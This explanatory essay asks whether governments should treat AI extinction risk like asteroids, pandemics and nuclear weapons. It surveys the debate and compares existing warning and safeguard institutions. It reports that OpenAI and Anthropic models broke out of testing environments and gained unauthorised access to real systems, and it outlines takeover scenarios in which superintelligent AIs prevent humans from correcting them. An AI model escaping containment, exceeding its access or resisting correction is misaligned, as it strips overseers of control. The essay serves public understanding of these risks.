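# Should AI risk be handled like asteroids and pandemics, or dismissed? The policy disagreement

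## The two positions and what they are about

People have long disagreed about whether governments should prepare for the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) destroys humanity or permanently takes power away from it. In September 2026 the disagreement reached the US president. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Six days later President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a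 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Coxon had spent about three years in the industry, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied within hours that Coxon was right about what the staff believe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. These statements are good evidence of what people inside two companies think, but much weaker evidence that those people are right.

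Coxon and Trump are near opposite ends of a policy dispute. Equal treatment is the position that AI risk deserves the same kinds of institutions and the same scale of effort as other threats to humanity's survival. Dismissal is the position, held for various reasons, that extinction or takeover by AI should not shape public policy. It applies only to that danger, and many people who dismiss extinction by AI still want strict laws against AI-assisted fraud or discrimination.

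### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The second half of that definition matters for AI because it includes a world where people survive but never again decide anything important. Surveys of AI researchers have used similar wording, such as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in one that Alexander (2026) cites in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. A global catastrophe kills or ruins a large share of humanity, but recovery is possible. The two differ in permanence more than in the number of deaths. A war that killed half the world's population would be a global catastrophe, and would become an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild.

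Loss of control is harder to define. Broadly, it means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, but some official definitions are stricter than others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. It requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If operators could not reliably shut down a model for an afternoon, that would meet the European definition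 but probably not the stricter one.

The gap has some practical importance because the law already uses the term "loss of control". California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) must identify and report. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, workable definition, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries.

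Loss of control is different from extinction: it concerns the relationship between people and machines, and extinction is one possible result. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says in a note that even where regaining control is impossible, the result need not be extinction or catastrophe, though its authors expect a poor and lasting outcome, perhaps the complete marginalisation of humanity. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without any loss of control, if a person used an obedient system to do enormous harm.

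The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that the likelihood and timing of any future risk were uncertain. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, so people could evidently still intervene. These incidents do not meet the strict definition of loss of control, but the models did, on a small scale and for a limited time, do something their operators had tried to prevent.

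### How AI might cause extinction

The extinction scenario begins with AI research, where AI systems already do part of the work of building better ones. As they do more of it, each generation could speed up the development of the next, taking AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a short time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that such systems might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, and note that AIs able to copy themselves could also outnumber us. Their goals might differ from ours. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the routes to disaster that Bengio described in 2023 include a person specifying a goal badly and a system pursuing a harmless goal through a step that does great damage. Further ahead, something like natural selection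 might favour AIs that behave selfishly. Machines with such goals and far greater ability than ours could stop people from correcting them. Humanity would then lose control over its future and might go extinct. Rendall and colleagues add that a race between the United States and China makes all this more likely, because each side has a reason to take less care over safety.

People dispute nearly every link in that chain. Some think AI research will not speed itself up as described. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the world. Others accept the premise of superintelligence but ask why it would want anything harmful, or how it would kill everyone. Two people can therefore reject the conclusion while agreeing on little else about AI.

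### The 2023 statement

The best-known statement of the case for handling AI risk like asteroids and pandemics is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the time of its release, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page also includes Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the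 climate writer Bill McKibben, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and several professors at Chinese universities. At the time of release, no leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook and a large AI developer, had signed, and neither had Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry.

The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a brief statement could unite experts who disagreed about specifics. As a result, the sentence commits its signatories to very little. It names no policy, agency, budget or probability. It also does not mention loss of control, so a signatory might have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

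On a modest reading, the word "alongside" puts AI on a list of dangers that governments ought to take seriously, without specifying how much effort each should receive. Hendrycks went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for new institutions and said, of the world's cooperation against nuclear war, that "the same level of effort is needed" for future AI. That would be fully equal treatment, but it is Hendrycks's interpretation, and the other signatories signed only the sentence itself.

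Amodei signed the sentence, and three years later Coxon left Amodei's company, Anthropic, in protest. Both men think AI might be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether to keep building it, which the sentence does not settle. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology first.

### Four reasons for dismissal

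People reject equal treatment on at least four grounds, which call for different answers and are not always compatible.

Calling the danger a "hoax", as Trump has, is the bluntest way to claim that it is not real. If AI is not going to take over, money spent preparing for a takeover is wasted.

A separate claim is that nobody can estimate the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called probabilities of AI doom "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary. Pinker was criticizing an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 percent. This objection is easy to confuse with the claim that the danger is unreal, but the two are in some tension. If the objection rules out an estimate of 30 percent, it also rules out an estimate of one in a million,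 so someone who thinks the probability is unknowable has no basis for being sure that it is tiny.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial gave the third reason in its headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The argument can work even if the long-term danger is real, but only if attention and political will are scarce and the warnings draw them away from people whom AI is already hurting. Those are claims about politics, so facts about machines will not settle them.

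Finally, some critics charge that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Alexander, who rejects the charge, describes several versions. In one, the warnings are advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In the version he considers most popular, the companies want rules so strict that only a few large, well-connected firms may build AI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a version of the charge that does not depend on anyone lying. He accepts that at least some of the companies believe their own warnings, but argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made them richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each new alarm with more money. Alexander replies that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is a fair answer to an accusation of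 bad faith, but it does little to answer Marcus's complaint, which is about the warnings' effect rather than the companies' motives.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), an earlier attempt to sort these views, groups several dozen objections under six headings, including priorities, technical objections and ethical objections. The paper is partisan. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the risk is grave, borrows the vocabulary of climate-change denial and discusses ways of reducing scepticism. His list is still useful. The technical objections are mostly claims that the danger is not real, and the objections about priorities include the preference for short-term concerns. A few views on the list fit none of the four grounds. People who hold one of these, "Let the Smarter Beings Win", might accept that the danger is real and not mind it.

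The list does not include the claim that warnings about AI are good for business. Yampolskiy saw the opposite conflict of interest. He expected AI companies to play down the danger, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes, because regulation would cost them money. Five years later, several of those companies' chief executives were asking for more government oversight, and the suspicion was now that their warnings served their business interests. Trump was baffled that business leaders would ask for regulation that might ruin them.

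### Marcus and Pinker

The reasons people give are easier to classify than the people themselves. Marcus and Pinker both appear above as examples of dismissal, but neither thinks AI is safe.

Marcus published his reply to Coxon two days after the resignation. He tells readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, but he defends Coxon against attempts to smear him and agrees that the leading companies are guilty of hubris. According to the reply's subtitle, AI is "already causing harms" and there are many real risks, which the constant focus on the end of the world has made worse. Marcus also presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually.

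Marcus's record in 2023 is even harder to classify. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Marcus signed it. Two months later, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) recounts, he declined to sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which mentioned extinction but demanded no policy. Anyone inferring his views on regulation from his views on extinction would have expected him to oppose the drastic policy he had endorsed in March.

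Pinker's case is similar, though his tone is more dismissive. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate and stood by the claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the well-known scenario in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. The letter's subtitle, however, reads "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." Pinker's much longer November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), distinguishes in its subtitle between "AI safety", which he considers a sensible concern, and "AI doom", which he considers a mistake.

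The other camp is no more uniform. Coxon thinks that avoiding catastrophe may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hubinger shares his fears but has stayed at Anthropic. Altman and Amodei want development to slow down, but both run companies that are leading it. The 2023 pause letter set off a quarrel between people worried about AI's existing social effects and people worried about future, more powerful systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described this quarrel as a "nascent, identity-based conflict". The phrase seems apt, because once people treat a position as an identity, they infer a person's other opinions from it, and those inferences are wrong for Marcus and Pinker.

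It may fail for Alexander too. Robbins read the long pieces that Alexander and Pinker wrote against each other and concluded that both think AI is dangerous, both want it regulated and neither wants it banned. Robbins was writing satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, and may have smoothed over real differences. But if the reading is roughly right, Alexander could vote for much the same law as Pinker, even though Alexander puts the chance of extinction at more than one in four and Pinker finds most such scenarios preposterous.

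## How governments handle asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons

The Center for AI Safety's statement puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and people who share its concern often add asteroids. Governments handle these three dangers differently. Searching for asteroids costs a few hundred million dollars a year and doesn't restrict what anyone does. Tracking nuclear material means sending inspectors into other countries' factories. Pandemic policy involves both monitoring and restrictions. A person who wants AI handled "like" these dangers might therefore want better monitoring or legal limits on what companies may build.

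### Searching for asteroids

Most of what astronomers know about dangerous asteroids comes from surveys that the US Congress asked NASA to carry out. The first, begun in 1998, looked for asteroids wider than a kilometre, which could do damage worldwide. By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 of them and estimated that about 50 remained undiscovered, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

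In 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder target, which was to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, by 2020. NASA missed the deadline and had found only about 45 percent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the figure at about 40 percent of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). Fast was probably rounding down, since the August 2025 count of 11,373 is already 45 percent of 25,000. On either figure, more than half of these asteroids are still undiscovered. According to an older NASA estimate, finishing the catalogue would remove 99 percent of the risk to people from undetected asteroids.

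NASA is relying mainly on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope built for the search, to finish its asteroid catalogue. Budget constraints have delayed the telescope's planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, although the team is working towards a launch as early as September 2027. Grav (2023) estimated that the catalogue would be about 76 percent complete after the telescope's first five years. The Inspector General's office estimates that meeting the mandate will take 10 to 12 years of operation. If so, NASA will reach its 2020 target in the late 2030s.

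The sums are small for a national programme. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, which left about $38 million for everything else. Congress then gave the telescope $300 million, more than NASA had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that House appropriators proposed at least $283.7 million for 2027. The White House wanted to cut the NASA division that funds planetary defence by 26 percent, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

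Congress has protected the telescope, but in May 2025 the office that coordinates US planetary defence had only one full-time civil servant and one contractor. The NASA Office of Inspector General had criticised much the same arrangement in 2014. Two observatories also told auditors that they had put off maintenance, and one of them needed to replace two old cameras. Yet public support for the work is unusually strong, and six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

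### Warning and deflection

Astronomers rate threatening asteroids from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of a collision with the damage it would do. Level 0 means no real hazard, and level 10 means a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, and they usually drop back within days, once observers have measured their orbits better. Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision capable of local destruction, which merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. Most known asteroids never come near these levels. In February 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA) knew of 40,792 near-Earth asteroids and listed 1,905 objects as possible impactors (ESA, *Newsletter February 2026*, 2026).

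Two international bodies, both endorsed by the United Nations, coordinate the response to a threatening asteroid, but neither can order a government to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, links the observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. It must issue a warning when any object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, chaired by ESA, brings together space agencies that might have to send a spacecraft. Under its guideline, mission planning starts when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years.

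Space agencies have tested deflection once. In September 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, at about 14,000 miles per hour. The collision shortened the orbit of Dimorphos by about half an hour, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. ESA's *Newsletter March 2026* (2026) reports that Hera, a European spacecraft sent to examine the result, had nearly finished the manoeuvres that would take it there. DART showed that a spacecraft can change the path of an asteroid of that size and type, but it left no spacecraft ready to launch, and Fast warned in February 2026 that nobody could deflect an asteroid at that time.

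### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The warning system had its first real use in January 2025. The fullest account is by Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, who interviewed 36 specialists and read about 900 emails. The office that ran the US response commissioned his review, so the review's praise for that office is somewhat less trustworthy than its reports of failure.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that an automated survey telescope in Chile detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at a little over twice the distance of the Moon. Telescopes in Arizona and Australia confirmed it within hours, as did an independent astronomer in Japan using a 26-centimetre reflector. Three centres, in California and Italy, separately calculated a chance of about 0.05 percent that it would hit Earth on 22 December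 2032. By the end of the month it was at level 1 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10.

Further observations usually lower such a probability, but this one rose because astronomers were ruling out possible orbits that missed Earth while the orbits that hit it remained. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, estimated a 70 percent chance that the probability would pass 1 percent. He was by then doing much of the work from home in Idaho, because wildfires had forced colleagues in California to evacuate and shut down their servers.

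The three centres agreed on 27 January that the probability had crossed 1 percent. Since the asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, that took it to level 3, the highest for any object since Apophis in 2004. The notifications went out in order:

- On the evening of 28 January, Fast alerted NASA's leaders, the White House science office, the State Department, the Space Force and the US disaster agency. The message included the words "This is not an exercise."
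- On 29 January the warning network notified the United Nations and the mission planning group. It had never done this outside a drill.
- On 30 January the UN's space office passed the warning to member states.

The mission planning group met on 5 February and decided not to start designing a mission. The asteroid met the group's guideline, but it would stay visible until April or May, and waiting for better measurements would cause little delay. NASA also withheld a map of where the asteroid might strike, because most of the possible paths missed Earth. An amateur put a fairly accurate map online anyway, and a newspaper then redrew it, adding several countries to the possible strike area.

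NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, while the two European centres estimated 2.8 and 2.3 percent. NASA's figure was the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). New observations overnight cut the estimate to 1.5 percent. By 20 February it was below 1 percent, and on 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 percent and ended the warning.

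There was still a small chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. By June 2025 that chance had risen to 4.3 percent, and the asteroid was too faint to see with any telescope on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope photographed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that those images ruled out an impact.

Astronomers also learned from the episode where the system was weak. Radar would have settled the question much sooner, but the asteroid was within range of NASA's Goldstone radar for only about two days after its discovery, and nobody told the three people who operate it, who were away for the holidays. The larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have reached in a week the precision that other telescopes took months to reach. NASA has since tried out an automatic alert for asteroids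 that reach level 1. Drills had taught people to start planning a deflection at that level, which proved far too early.

Some weaknesses are harder to fix. If the asteroid had faded from view with its chance of impact still above 1 percent, the world would have had to wait until 2028 for better measurements, leaving four years to act. NASA engineers calculated that a scouting spacecraft would have needed to launch in December 2025, and their lead analyst, Brent Barbee, said nobody can currently prepare one that fast. Smaller asteroids fade even sooner. For a 10-metre object on the same path, only Webb could have ruled out an impact before the object faded from view, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many objects as current surveys do,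 so such cases will become more common.

Still, officials roughly followed the rules, acting at a threshold they had agreed years earlier, and did so during a change of US administration. It helped that almost every step was cheap. Sending an email at a 1 percent chance of impact costs nothing if the danger then goes away. Designing a spacecraft is expensive, but the planners had time to wait, and they did.

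### Reporting and declaring a pandemic

The rules for outbreaks are older and have stronger legal force. Nearly every country is bound by the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after China concealed the early spread of the disease SARS. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak must assess it within 48 hours. The regulations then give it four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
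- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza. WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

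The head of WHO can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an expert committee. The decision is a judgement about the severity of an outbreak, on which experts often disagree, rather than a fixed threshold like the 1 percent used for asteroids. The declaration allows WHO to recommend measures such as screening travellers, but governments may ignore them, and WHO cannot punish a country that hides an outbreak. Amendments in force since September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

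Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly told the world about the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Such bans could give health ministers a reason to hesitate before reporting another variant.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In response to Covid-19, governments negotiated a further treaty on preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines. A committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports. Under the agreement, WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Its provisions on production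 are the first in any international agreement to require countries to work towards spreading the manufacture of medical products more widely, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly*.

The agreement is not yet law anywhere, and countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under this annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get access to the vaccines and drugs that companies make from them. The agreement's target is for participating manufacturers to set aside 20 percent of their production during a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation.

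Negotiators missed a May 2026 deadline to finish the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. Developing countries want each company or laboratory to sign a binding contract when it receives a pathogen (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). They fear that they will hand over samples and then wait at the back of the queue, as many did for Covid-19 vaccines. When talks resumed in September, nearly every regional bloc that spoke raised the question of contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Delegates were also still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The new deadline is May 2027, and in November governments reaffirmed that they meant to meet it (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*,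 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

Fletcher (2026) reported in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* that the UN General Assembly looked likely to approve a declaration on pandemic readiness. Such declarations are not binding. Governments can agree that pandemics are dangerous much more easily than they can settle who gives what to whom.

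The United States will probably not join the pandemic agreement. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His administration also left the negotiations on the agreement and rejected the amendments to the health regulations. The United States had been WHO's largest funder and is home to several of the main vaccine makers, so its absence weakens the agency and any plan to share what those companies produce. The remaining members agreed to raise their fees by 20 percent. WHO's base budget is now $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, which has to cover outbreaks and its other health work.

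### Dangerous research and synthetic DNA

Unlike the measures described so far, some pandemic rules restrict what people can do in the laboratory. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to hold a pathogen on an official list, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register with the government, accept inspections and have its staff cleared by the FBI. Breaking these rules can be a crime.

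Governments have had more trouble with research that makes pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. Its defenders say it helps scientists recognise threats before they emerge. Critics answer that one accident could start the pandemic the work is supposed to prevent. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, resumed funding in 2017 with a review of each project, and published a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime. Officials missed the deadline. These policies work mainly through federal grants, so a privately funded laboratory can largely avoid them.

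Synthetic DNA creates a different problem, because a person with the right sequence may not need a sample of the pathogen. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail for about $100,000. Companies that sell DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many do so voluntarily, and an industry group whose members screen their orders says they account for about 80 percent of the market. But anyone with bad intentions can go to a seller who does not check. In 2024, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The May 2025 order called for a revised version of this policy within 90 days, and officials missed that deadline too.

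### Nuclear safeguards

States have accepted the most intrusive controls for nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. To show they are keeping this promise, they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check. Inspectors count and weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work from microscopic particles. They look for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency spends somewhat more than €150 million a year from its regular budget on verification, about half what NASA spends on planetary defence.

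This works because a bomb needs one of two materials that are scarce and hard to make. The system was originally better at checking what a country had declared than at finding what it had hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to those they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Most countries have since accepted it, but they are not obliged to. The treaty also requires much less of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which choose what to open to inspection.

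### Tools that watch and tools that restrict

These measures fall into two kinds. Monitoring and preparation measures help people detect a danger sooner or cope with it better, while leaving everyone free to carry on. Examples include asteroid surveys, the Torino scale, outbreak notifications, drills and vaccine stockpiles. Restrictions forbid an activity or allow it only on conditions. They include laboratory licences, compulsory DNA screening, nuclear safeguards and outright bans. Safeguards count as a restriction even though an IAEA camera only records, because the camera helps enforce a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

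Monitoring has worked well for asteroids, although nobody has yet had to deal with one on course to hit a city. For pandemics, most of the system failed during Covid-19. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019, and Chinese officials took until 3 January to answer its request for information, although the regulations allow only 24 hours. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later concluded that WHO could have declared it a week earlier, but considered it a worse failure that many governments did little after the declaration, which was the highest alarm that then existed. The panel called February 2020 a lost month.

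Preparation on paper also predicted very little about how well countries would handle Covid-19. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then did badly. Britain had rehearsed for years, mainly for influenza, and its official inquiry found that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. South Korea did much better in 2020, having changed its laws after an outbreak in 2015 so that laboratories could start using new tests quickly. Vaccines were the great success of the pandemic response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and because researchers had already spent years on related viruses and the new vaccine technology, the first people outside trials received a fully tested vaccine that December. By then Covid-19 had killed millions. Critics of the lockdowns draw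 a different lesson from 2020, about the harm that overreaction can do.

Restrictions also have a mixed record, which depends heavily on whether anyone checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which other governments could not confirm until defectors described it. Even careful restrictions can fail. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep smallpox virus, yet in 2014 workers clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials.

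Nuclear safeguards have done better, with serious exceptions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Inspectors had warned about both Iran and North Korea years earlier, but they had no power to stop the activities they found, and other governments could not agree on how to stop them.

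Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Safeguards are probably part of the reason there are fewer, but so are American promises to defend allies, the cost of a bomb and many countries' lack of interest in having one. Historians disagree about how much each contributed.

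## The argument for giving AI the same treatment

Advocates of equal treatment seldom write their argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. States should guard against unlikely disasters in proportion to the expected loss, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss it would cause.
2. An AI catastrophe is at least as likely as disasters that states already guard against.
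3. Useful measures against an AI catastrophe exist, at an acceptable cost.
4. AI is similar enough to those other dangers for the same kinds of institution to work.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should want governments to handle AI much as they handle asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Even someone who accepts only the first three should want governments to spend money on the danger, though perhaps through institutions very different from an asteroid warning network or the IAEA.

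Critics attack different premises. Trump ("hoax") and Pinker ("preposterous") deny premise 2. People who think nobody can estimate the danger also reject premise 2, and if they are right, premise 1 is hard to use, because an expected loss can't be calculated without a probability. The complaint about distraction bears on premise 3, because supporters of the policy have to count any neglect of present harms against it. The complaint about the companies also bears on premise 3, since rules that only a few rich firms can satisfy do harm that doesn't appear in any budget. It weakens premise 2 a little too, because some of the evidence for the danger is testimony from people who work for those firms. Other critics reject premise 4 because AI, unlike an asteroid, doesn't follow a calculable orbit, and some of them accept all the other premises. Hardly anyone in politics attacks premise 1 openly,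 but some philosophers do, because they think multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to absurd decisions.

### Big bang, low bar

Premise 1 is close to common sense, but people easily forget it. Price (2023) suspects that one reason is the lack of a slogan, and offers his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as one. It means that the bigger the possible damage, the lower the probability at which people should start to take a danger seriously. Price is a philosopher and a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is hardly a neutral observer, but he says his point does not depend on which AI experts are right.

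His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, the elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had foreseen the problem six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that flying was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one asking whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers.

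NASA's management told the commission investigating the accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked NASA's engineers, who estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two of them, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was close and management's figure was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. Flying on schedule might have been defensible at a risk of 1 in 100,000, but at 1 in 100, with seven lives at stake, waiting for warmer weather was plainly the better choice.

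Seven deaths are very few compared with eight billion, so Price suggests commercial aviation as a stricter standard. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. The limit is hard to apply because Price does not say what counts as one "flight" for AI. If it is a year, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per century, far below most estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons. Airlines also achieved their safety record partly by investigating crashes, which would be impossible after extinction.

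Price borrows a comparison between hospitals and courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart attacks so as not to miss a real one, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict an innocent one. Both are right, because each is avoiding the worse mistake. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so people who want to set the danger aside need a very strong case. He calls the dismissive tone of *Nature*'s 2023 editorial "little short of reckless".

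Price's principle seems right for precautions with little downside. Keeping a patient in overnight doesn't require much evidence of a heart attack, but opening the chest does. Banning a technology that may help to cure diseases would also require a lot of evidence. The principle therefore strongly supports the kind of monitoring that astronomers do, but gives much weaker support to restrictions like those on nuclear technology.

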